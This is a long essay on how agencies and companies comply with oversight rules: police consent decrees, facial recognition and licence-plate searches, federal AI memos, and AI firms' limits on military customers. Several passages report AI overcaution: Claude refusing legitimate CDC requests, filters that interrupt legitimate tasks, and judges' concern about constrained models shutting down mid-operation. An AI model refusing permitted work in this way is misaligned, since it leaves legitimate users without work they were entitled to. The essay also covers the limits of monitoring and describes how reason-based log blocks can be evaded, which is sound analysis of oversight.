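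*What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025) examined the Justice Department's investigation of Seattle's police from March to December 2011, which drew little public outrage. The department announced no new rules during that time, so officers were responding only to the knowledge that outsiders were looking. They made 24 percent fewer stops on their own initiative. Serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 or 3 percent. Over 90 percent of the reduction came from traffic and suspicious-activity stops, which had made up only 55 percent of the total. Officers seem to have cut back on the stops that were both easiest to criticize and least useful against crime.

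After the investigation, Seattle's arrest reports were also 42 words longer on average, an increase of 26 percent. Campbell says officers may have written more to guard against criticism. An auditor who read only the reports could not tell whether officers were thinking harder about their arrests or just defending them at greater length.

Campbell also describes 2024 research by Bocar Ba and Roman Rivera, which found that oversight without public outrage reduced misconduct and did not change the amount of policing or crime. Outside scrutiny therefore need not make the public less safe, but its effects depend on which activities officers give up, and one study of one city is not enough to show what would happen in others.

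Decrees are also slow and expensive. The Los Angeles decree lasted from 2001 to 2013. The Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* concludes that Chicago's decree has had little or no measurable impact and suggests that the city either resisted reform or had already made the important changes. *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026), a report by PORAC, California's main association of police officers, complains that monitors reward following procedure over results such as less misconduct. The association has an obvious interest in lighter supervision, but its complaint describes the risk of paper compliance.

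### When supervision ends

Pittsburgh's police worked under a decree from April 1997 to September 2002. About a year later, researchers found that the main reforms were still in place. Chanin (2015), in *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform*, followed the city for longer and found that civilians made an average of 556 allegations a year against officers under the decree and 822 a year in the six years afterwards, an increase of 48 percent.

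Allegations had been rising during the decree too, which weakens the case that ending it caused the increase. More complaints can also mean that people trust the complaint system more. In the years after supervision ended, Pittsburgh changed mayors three times, had four new police chiefs and went through a budget crisis. Chanin draws no causal conclusion. His sample is also selective, because only three of the 11 departments that had completed their agreements were willing or able to share data. He notes that suicide prevention and education in Arizona's juvenile prisons similarly declined after federal control ended in 2007.

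A federal decree can also end because the government loses interest in it. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that the Trump administration had moved to terminate several existing decrees, and that the departure of many Justice Department lawyers had put the future of New Orleans's agreement in doubt. A judge must still approve ending a decree, but depends on lawyers to argue that the police are violating it. In *Handschu* those lawyers represent the people under surveillance, so a change of administration in Washington does not remove them.

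### From roads and factories to a secret agency or an AI company

The people and firms audited in these studies could not rewrite the rules. A village head on Java had no power over the national audit program. Gujarat's factories asked the High Court to throw out their audit requirement and lost. In the model's terms, the experiments raised *p* while *K*, the cost of rewriting, stayed prohibitively high. They did not test what an institution does when changing the rule is easier than obeying it.

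These studies are a better guide to an FBI field office than to the attorney general. Agents in Kansas City cannot change the Bureau's rules, so an audit they know is coming should affect them much as it affected the villages. The Justice Department's inspector general could test this by announcing a full review of 28 of the 56 field offices, chosen at random, and later comparing their files with the others' using the same checklist. The studies' results may not carry over to attorneys general and company boards, because they can change their rules.

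The studies also relied on evidence outside the paperwork. Engineers could dig up a road, and a chemist could take a second sample from a chimney. An auditor of a secret agency usually has only the files that the agency's staff wrote. AI companies fall between the two. An outsider with access to the same model can repeat a safety test, much as the engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings. But nobody can reconstruct what a customer did with the model on a closed network unless the system kept a log that the customer could not turn off.

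Random assignment would also be harder with a few large AI companies than with hundreds of textile plants, because few evaluators have the necessary skills and each would need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem for complex audits and suggested assigning an auditor for longer than a year. Who pays the evaluators matters however they are assigned, and paying them from a central fund would work as well with five companies as with 500.

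Finally, the audits had consequences because someone who could impose a penalty learned the results. On Java that was the whole village, and in Gujarat it was a regulator that could cut off electricity. By contrast, the public could read GAO's 2026 report on FBI assessments only after the press obtained it.

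## How government agencies follow their own AI rules

Most of what the public knows about how agencies follow their own AI rules comes from defense lawyers, reporters and researchers who obtained records of particular searches. Few auditors have examined this the way the Justice Department's inspector general examined FBI informant files. In the known cases, officers skipped the step that took the most work, or got around a limit on their own system by using someone else's.

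### A match as a lead

Face recognition software converts a picture of a face into numbers, compares them with a database of faces and lists the closest matches. It usually returns candidates whether or not the person is in the database, and a stranger who looks similar can come first. Many police departments therefore have a rule that a match is only a lead and officers must find other evidence before making an arrest.

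Under New York's procedure, described in NYPD's *Facial Recognition* (2026), a trained investigator compares the two faces feature by feature, colleagues review the result, and a supervisor approves it. The report that goes to the detective carries a warning that a match is not probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest. The department writes that it has never arrested anyone solely because of a face recognition result.

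For a January 2025 article, *Washington Post* reporters examined documents from 23 other police departments, according to Slashdot's *Arrested by AI*, which quotes the article. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarizes the findings. Officers in 15 of the departments, across 12 states, ignored local standards and arrested people with no evidence beyond a facial recognition match. In most cases they did not gather basic information such as alibis.

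One of the people they arrested was Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis. A transit police detective ran a poor-quality image through the software and built a case against one of the people in the results, according to the copy of the *Post* article in the AI Incident Database. The detective later acknowledged that Gatlin had no apparent ties to the crime scene and no history of violence. Gatlin went to jail because he could not pay the $75,000 cash bond. It took him more than two years to clear his name.

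The figure of 15 departments out of 23 counts every department with at least one such arrest, so it does not show how often officers break the rule. If a department made 100 arrests after matches and had a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule each time, it would have a 63 percent chance of breaking it at least once and being counted. The *Post*'s finding is therefore consistent with both routine disregard and occasional lapses. Calculating the rate would require a count of all the arrests that followed matches, and few departments keep records of their use of the technology.

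Even officers who look for other evidence may find some that only seems independent of the software's match. They often put the matched person's photograph in an array and ask the witness to choose. But the software picked that person for looking like the suspect, so the witness may make the same mistake.

These shortcuts seldom come to light because the people police arrest often do not know that software picked them out. Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear* makes this point in discussing an earlier *Post* investigation based on records of more than 1,000 criminal cases from departments in 15 states. Mitha Nandagopalan, a lawyer with the Innocence Project, told The Daily Record (2026) that officers who leave the software search out of their warrant papers are "hiding or burying the unreliable step".

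A judge who learns that police relied on a facial recognition match can throw out the resulting evidence. In January 2025 Judge Richard McMonagle in Cleveland did so in a murder case because police had used a match from Clearview AI to get a search warrant. Clearview compares a photograph with billions of images it has collected, many from social media, and tells its customers that the results are not admissible in court. McMonagle compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, which is not enough by itself for a warrant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*.

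Detroit's police now work under a version of this rule, and they cannot drop it on their own. They arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 because of a false facial recognition match. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* lists at least 14 such arrests by American police, including his. The city settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024 and agreed that officers would not arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a photo lineup that merely followed from a match. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

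### A search through the fire department

The New York police patrol guide also limits the department's software to searching arrest and parole photographs, unless a top commander approves a wider search in a specific case for a stated reason. This rules out Clearview for ordinary investigations.

On April 20, 2024, during protests at Columbia University, somebody allegedly threw an object at a student. The police ran an image of the suspect through their own software, got no match, and published a wanted notice. Up to this point they had followed the rule, and as a result had not found the suspect. *The People of the State of New York v. Zuhdi A*, the court's decision in the case, available on FindLaw, reproduces the emails that followed.

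At 3:46 p.m. on June 3, a fire marshal wrote to the detective on the case. Fire marshals have full police powers in New York City, and the fire department had its own Clearview license. The marshal had run the image from the notice through Clearview and got hundreds of results from around the web, including pictures from a 2022 high school graduation. The detective watched a video of the ceremony and by 5:50 p.m. had a name, a date of birth and a driver's license number.

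The marshal then took the young man's license photograph from state motor vehicle records, which by law the state releases only under a court order, warrant or subpoena, with narrow exceptions. The police altered the features in the photograph and put it in a photo array, and the student picked it out. They arrested the young man, Zuhdi Ahmed, a pro-Palestinian protester, and prosecutors charged him with a hate crime. According to the judge, no other evidence in the record tied him to the incident.

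Prosecutors said the marshal had acted unprompted, though they gave two different accounts of what the marshal had seen. The judge thought the emails left open whether the police had asked for help. Either way, the judge wrote, the detective had tacitly adopted the search, which "clearly" violated police policy.

The patrol guide makes supervisors responsible for monitoring compliance, but the defense's work exposed the breach. Prosecutors learned of the fire department's part only after Ahmed's lawyer prompted them to question the detective. They then failed to obtain and hand over the fire department's records in time, and in June 2025 the judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had not been ready for trial by the legal deadline.

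Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* lists the breach of policy among the reasons for the dismissal, but its effect was indirect. The unauthorized search made the fire department's records important to the defense, and the missing records led to the dismissal. Had the prosecutors produced them promptly, Ahmed might have gone to trial on the same identification. This fits *Caceres*, in which the Supreme Court held that investigators' violation of their agency's own manual did not require excluding the evidence.

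The month after the dismissal, the Legal Aid Society, which had represented Ahmed, sued the fire department for records of its use of face recognition. That September it asked the city's Department of Investigation to look into apparent violations of police policy, according to Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition, Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025).

The police revised their published policy in February 2026 to comply with a new city law. A search outside the arrest and parole photographs now needs the approval of three named officials. The patrol guide had required approval from either of two. The provisions on other agencies cover searches that the police run for them, but not searches they run for the police. The general ban probably covers these, as the judge held in Ahmed's case, but the police could have made this explicit in the revision and did not. Ahmed's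 case also does not contradict the claim that nobody has ever been arrested solely on a match, because a witness picked him out afterwards.

Federal investigators have used outside systems too. In 2021 GAO reported that 14 federal agencies had staff who used other organizations' face recognition systems in criminal investigations, and that 13 of those agencies did not keep track of which systems they used. An agency that does not track this cannot enforce a limit on its own software, because it does not know when its staff use another system instead.

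### The Homeland Security directive and Mobile Fortify

The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), adopted Directive 026-11 on face recognition in September 2023. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes from website Directive on Face Recognition and Face Capture Technologies*, the directive ruled out "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring". Staff were not supposed to use a match as the sole basis for civil enforcement, the legal category that covers most immigration arrests. The directive also set up a process for approving each use of the technology.

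The department carried out at least some of this. In January 2025 it published a report on its systems' accuracy rates and privacy protections, according to ID Tech's *DHS Report Details Accuracy Rates in Federal Facial Recognition Programs* (2025). Because the department wrote the report itself, it is better evidence of testing than of whether agents in the field obeyed the limits.

The directive was still on the department's website on February 14, 2025, and disappeared shortly afterwards. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* also dates the removal to that month. Neither account reports a formal order rescinding it.

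ICE and CBP agents then began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from a picture of their face or fingerprints. It draws on government databases with more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as on people they suspect of being in the country illegally, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* criticizes ICE for deploying the app while it was still in beta testing. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse to Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports, based on an internal document obtained through a public records request, that people may not refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens.

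In November 2025 a coalition of advocacy groups compared this practice with the directive in a letter to the department, EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025). They wrote that agents are apparently allowed to treat a match as definitive proof of someone's immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. If so, the practice seems to conflict with the ban on using a match as the sole basis for enforcement.

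Agents who arrest people on a match alone are violating the directive if it is still in force. If the department has rescinded it, they are complying with whatever replaced it. Taking the text off a website takes almost no effort, and it leaves a person whom agents have scanned, or a member of Congress, unable to tell whether the directive still applies.

The department told reporters that it would not confirm or deny its methods. In November 2025 CBP launched a similar app, Mobile Identify, for local police who help with immigration enforcement, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*. Lawmakers have demanded that ICE stop using Mobile Fortify, and Chicago and Illinois have sued the department over it, according to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026). The lawsuit could force the department to disclose which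 rules its agents work under. The inspector general could also examine this, but has complained to Congress about losing access to some of the department's databases.

### Who reads the license plate logs

Flock Safety sells police departments roadside cameras that record the license plate of each passing car. Departments can share their data, so an officer in one state can search plate records from another. The system prompts the officer for a reason or a case number and logs the search. Many departments promised their communities not to let immigration authorities use the data, and the logs could be used to check whether they kept that promise.

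*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a University of Washington report, found that from at least May to August 2025, Border Patrol apparently had access to data from at least ten local agencies in Washington State that had never explicitly authorized it. The researchers called this the "back door". At least eight other agencies appeared to have shared their data with Border Patrol directly. Police officers, mostly from other states, also searched Washington's data on behalf of immigration authorities, which the researchers called the "side door".

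Renton, a suburb of Seattle, was one of the departments they named. Its deputy chief, Ryan Rutledge, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that nobody there had clicked a box to let federal agencies in. Departments blamed confusion over a setting called national lookup, which opens a department's data to others across the country. Renton temporarily shut off outside access while it checked its settings. The department seems to have wanted its rule followed, since it acted soon after outsiders told it about the searches, but it had not known of them before then.

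Flock told Senator Ron Wyden that 75 percent of its police customers had joined its national lookup, the ACLU reports. In Virginia, outside agencies searched drivers' records more than 7 million times in 12 months, and about 3,000 of those searches, or roughly one in 2,300, concerned immigration. A police chief who glanced at a few hundred entries would probably have seen none of them, so finding them required going through the whole log.

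In Texas, local officers ran immigration searches although ICE had no contract with Flock. A sheriff's office in Johnson County also searched for a woman who, it said, had given herself an abortion, according to The Barbed Wire (2025). In August 2026, a report by the New York privacy group S.T.O.P. (2026) described searches that police in Nassau County, Beacon, Glen Cove and Cheektowaga ran explicitly for ICE, including some for drivers not suspected of a crime.

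Officers sometimes typed frank reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reviewed logs from June 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 80 agencies had used language that stereotyped Romani people, Techdirt reports. The officers probably did not expect outsiders to read what they typed. Those who now know that reporters read the logs can write "investigation" instead, so later logs may be less informative.

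Departments can also redact logs so heavily that nobody can check them. El Cajon, California, released 46,371 entries with the reason and the license plate blacked out in every one, according to Have I Been Flocked, a website that campaigns against the cameras. California's attorney general had already sued the city in October 2025, alleging that it broke state law by sharing plate data with agencies outside the state.

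Some uses may not appear as searches. Each camera can compare passing plates with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles and alert police to a match. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) found that agencies across the country use a list that targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. Officers don't have to run a search to get these alerts, so they enter no reason that a researcher could examine.

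These disclosures led some cities and Flock itself to act. By February 2026 some cities were dropping Flock's cameras, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). In August the company's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that cities could now block outside searches tied to immigration, as Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. A city can use this option to keep its promise without reading millions of entries. But if the block depends on the reason an officer types, the officer can get past it by typing a different one.

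### The budget office's rules for federal agencies

The broadest American rules for government AI are in memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The memo covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely impact. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, keep a human accountable, let people appeal, and ask users and the public for feedback. The memo does not cover national security systems.

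An agency's own chief AI officer may waive any of these practices for a particular system by stating in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must record each waiver and report it to the budget office. Because the officer works for the agency that wants the system, this check is internal, as the COINTELPRO reviews were.

A new administration can also change such rules easily. The memo replaced one that President Biden's budget office had issued in March 2024, which gave agencies until December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. The new memo moved the deadline to April 2026. It also dropped requirements that agencies look for discrimination and, where practicable, let people opt out of decisions by AI.

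Shortly before the new deadline, the FBI had not completed the required work on bias, safety and performance, and other Justice Department agencies said theirs was in progress, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. This was not yet a breach for systems already in use, because they had until April. ICE agents were already using Mobile Fortify to scan people in the street. Homeland Security's inventory for 2025 listed it as high-impact and deployed, but ICE had not finished its impact assessment.

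Outsiders learned of the unfinished assessments from the inventories of AI uses that Congress requires agencies to publish. But GAO found in 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses had given incomplete or inaccurate information. In August 2026 the FBI's top AI official said that the Bureau had 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The Bureau probably added some of these uses after the inventory, because its total had also more than doubled the year before. Agencies may also leave some sensitive uses off the public list, so outsiders cannot tell which uses are new and which the Bureau never disclosed.

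The FBI has followed some of its AI rules. The Justice Department's inspector general checked the Bureau against requirements in a defense law for 2023 and found that it had published an AI policy, set up an AI Ethics Council and taken an inventory of its AI uses, though it was still at an early stage of adopting AI. An auditor can confirm these steps from documents. It is harder to confirm that the council sometimes rejects or changes proposals, as it must to restrain the Bureau.

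### The FBI's rules on AI and elections

The secret FBI rules on AI and elections that Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute described in October 2026 are harder to assess. His demand to see the "triggers" unredacted implies that the Bureau has a written procedure and is withholding the conditions that activate it. Eddington also wrote that the FBI had created a post of "election executive" and that public traces of it had since disappeared. Kellie Hardiman held the post in February 2026, when the administration called state officials to a meeting about the midterm elections, and the FBI would not say when it had created the job, according to AlterNet's *FBI stays mum on 'election executive' position* (2026).

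Eddington's suspicion that the rules may be unconstitutional is based on their secrecy. The words that would explain the trigger are blacked out. It could be a low threshold for opening a case against people who post AI-made images of candidates, or the point at which agents must get a lawyer's approval. The second would be a safeguard, like the extra review that the FBI's Guide requires for political organizations.

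There is firmer evidence that the FBI considered using AI to judge whether signatures on mail-in ballots were genuine. Kohler and Clark (2026) reported in *FBI Has Looked at Using Questionable AI Tech to Review Signatures* that the Bureau explored this for tens of thousands of ballots from the 2020 election, which agents had seized in Fulton County, Georgia. Internal messages suggested that it would compare the signature on each ballot envelope with only one other. People do not sign identically every time, and experts said that a single comparison made apparent mismatches significantly more likely.

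According to one of the reporters' sources, some FBI staff tried to resist political pressure to find fraud, stressing the limits of the method and pointing out that nobody had used it on this scale. Another source expected the inquiry to continue whatever they found. If the Bureau relied on the results to accuse voters or officials, the system would probably count as high-impact under M-25-21, and the agency would have to test it first. Staff who doubted the method would then have a written rule to cite, as Jill Fields had the speech clause in Los Angeles, although the Bureau's chief AI officer could waive the testing requirement.

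### Why most of the known cases are breaches

Publicly known cases will exaggerate how often officers break the rules if they are treated as a sample of all searches. A breach may leave a wronged person with a reason to investigate. But when a detective looks at a poor match, checks an alibi and drops the lead, nobody writes a news story about it. There is no arrest, so there is no defendant, defense lawyer or judge to order the release of records.

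The known cases can also understate how often officers break the rules. According to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), the *Post* found eight wrongful arrests and warned that they were "probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments do not have to disclose their use of the technology. Someone who committed the crime and pleaded guilty has little reason to ask how the police found them, even if an officer broke the rule to do it. The *Post* could study only departments with detailed records, and those may supervise their officers better than departments that keep none.

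For these reasons, the published cases do not reliably show how common breaches are, though they give a better idea of how breaches happen and who notices them. Ahmed's lawyer uncovered the Clearview search, and academics told Renton about the federal access to its cameras. The public would not have heard of any breaches that the agencies' supervisors caught and corrected quietly.

Police departments could settle much of this without revealing anything about a particular case. The New York police already require an investigator, a colleague and a supervisor to review every match and record the result. The department could publish how many candidates reviewers rejected, how many they approved, how many approvals led to an arrest, and what kind of evidence supported each arrest. A reviewer who almost never rejects a candidate would stand out in those figures, much as the identical typing error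 did in the department's requests to use informants.

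## Limits AI companies place on military and government customers

An AI company can cut off a military customer that breaks its rules, as Microsoft did to an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025. But the customer can also leave. In February 2026 the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, for refusing to lift two limits on Claude's use. Within hours the Pentagon had a deal with a competitor, OpenAI, whose published terms rely heavily on existing law and the Pentagon's own policies.

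### How a limit reaches the user

An AI company can suspend a customer that breaks its usage policy. It can also build limits into the product by training the model to refuse some requests or by running filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and can block them. It can offer cloud-only access, keeping the model on computers it controls and letting customers reach it only over a network. It can also send its own staff to work alongside the customer's.

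Several of these weaken on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet and admits only people with security clearances.

| Limit | Inside a classified network | Who can see a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy or contract clause | Still binds the customer, but only as a promise | The customer |
| Refusals trained into the model | Still work, because they are part of the model | The customer |
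| Filters | Work if somebody installs and runs them there | Whoever runs them |
| Cloud-only access | Works if the company operates the classified service | The company's cleared staff, as far as the contract lets them look |
| Company staff on site | Works for staff with clearances | Those staff, who may not be free to tell anyone else |

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon provides the best evidence of how these limits work in practice. Since March 2025, military users have had access to Claude Gov, a special version of Claude, through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot read the Pentagon's requests, alter a model already in use or shut one down. A monitoring program scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot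 see the scores and the program cannot block anything. The judge called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer broke it, Anthropic would probably find out only from a contractor, a leak or the press.

An AI model can refuse a request without anyone reading logs, but it can also refuse legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. It also advertised Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, as refusing less often when handling classified material. The company that trains a model to refuse requests also decides how far to reduce those refusals for a particular customer.

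When breaches are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly legitimate requests. Suppose a military system handles a million requests, of which 100 break the rules, and a filter catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 10,100 requests to find 90 breaches. If it blocks everything it flags, it will interrupt about 10,000 legitimate tasks, perhaps in the middle of an operation. If it only reports them, people with security clearances must read about 112 requests for each breach they find.

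A filter that judges one request at a time may miss mass surveillance. An analyst who asks for a summary of one person's travel could be tracking a spy or working through a list of a million Americans, and the request would look the same either way.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft ran the computers its customer was using, so it was in a much stronger position than Anthropic to enforce its rules. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's eavesdropping agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that Israel's military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI products to harm people in Gaza.

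Microsoft then hired outside lawyers, who reviewed the company's own accounts, emails and messages. They did not read what the unit had stored, because Microsoft treats customers' content as private. They found support for parts of the report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On September 25 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

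No statute or court had required this, and it cost Microsoft some business with a military customer. But Microsoft had the evidence in its own records all along, and it acted only after reporters had published the story and employees had protested for months. The *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the recordings off Microsoft's servers within days of the first article, so the unit apparently kept its archive despite losing a supplier. Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military continued.

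### How companies loosened their written limits

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then removed those words but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or hurt people. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. By December 2024 it was working with the arms maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

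In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google responded by promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed these promises in February 2025. Two senior executives wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. In its revised principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law in general terms.

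In June 2024 Anthropic announced an exception allowing selected government agencies to use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, but kept its bans on weapons, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026 its policy for Pentagon users also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Such exceptions are harder for outsiders to notice than a deleted pledge, because they can be written into unpublished contracts.

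None of the three companies needed anyone's permission to narrow its limits. Narrower limits are not necessarily worse, since a company may defend two bans more firmly than twenty. Anthropic's last two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, faced a severe test within weeks.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. It granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans.

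On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At the time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was explaining the two bans by email to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a human, and that AI allowed new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

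During the same weeks, the Pentagon grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a legal news blog's summary of the case, press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor as the data company Palantir. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the executive's question as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic could not see any logs, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways it could learn how the Pentagon was using Claude.

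Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government does not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable.

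Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. That evening, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *All Lawful Use*, Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle for OpenAI's models to replace Claude. Altman said he had guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Observers wondered why Hegseth would grant Altman what he had just refused Amodei.

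Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The label frightened businesses well outside the military. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It kept its limits anyway, which is the strongest evidence so far that a company will restrict a customer even when doing so is very expensive. But the Pentagon could get a model elsewhere on terms it preferred.

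### Two lawsuits, two answers

On March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. Anthropic challenged its label under that law, along with Trump's order and the contractor ban, in federal court in San Francisco. Challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

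| | San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, two judges to one, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" a product and so deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The label, the government-wide ban and the contractor ban were unlawful | The exclusion stands |

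Lin ruled that the measures were retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects, and that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing beforehand. The Pentagon's case had narrowed during the lawsuit. In March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Once Anthropic showed that it had no access to a deployed model, the government argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other AI models, which left only its distrust of the company. Lin found that the government had prepared its reasons after Hegseth announced the result.

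Her ruling protects Anthropic more than it protects the company's limits on how its AI is used. She stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and her order does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. A military customer that dislikes one company's usage policy can therefore still buy from another company with a looser policy.

The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's motives were honorable but thought them irrelevant, writing that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." It accepted that there might be no "kill switch", but noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version and that the Pentagon will need new versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black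 box" at the oral argument in May. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The courts disagree most directly about motive. Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon kept buying and negotiating until the company rejected the clause. Lin relied on the Pentagon's memorandum, which stated that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Both pieces of evidence would fit if the refusal caused the break and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

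The result then depends on who has to prove what. Under Lin's analysis, Anthropic only had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and the government then had to prove that it would have acted anyway. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, agrees with her reading of the statute and objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when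 Congress's own account of the threats supported the opposite reading.

Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear its case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in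 three major cases since 2018.

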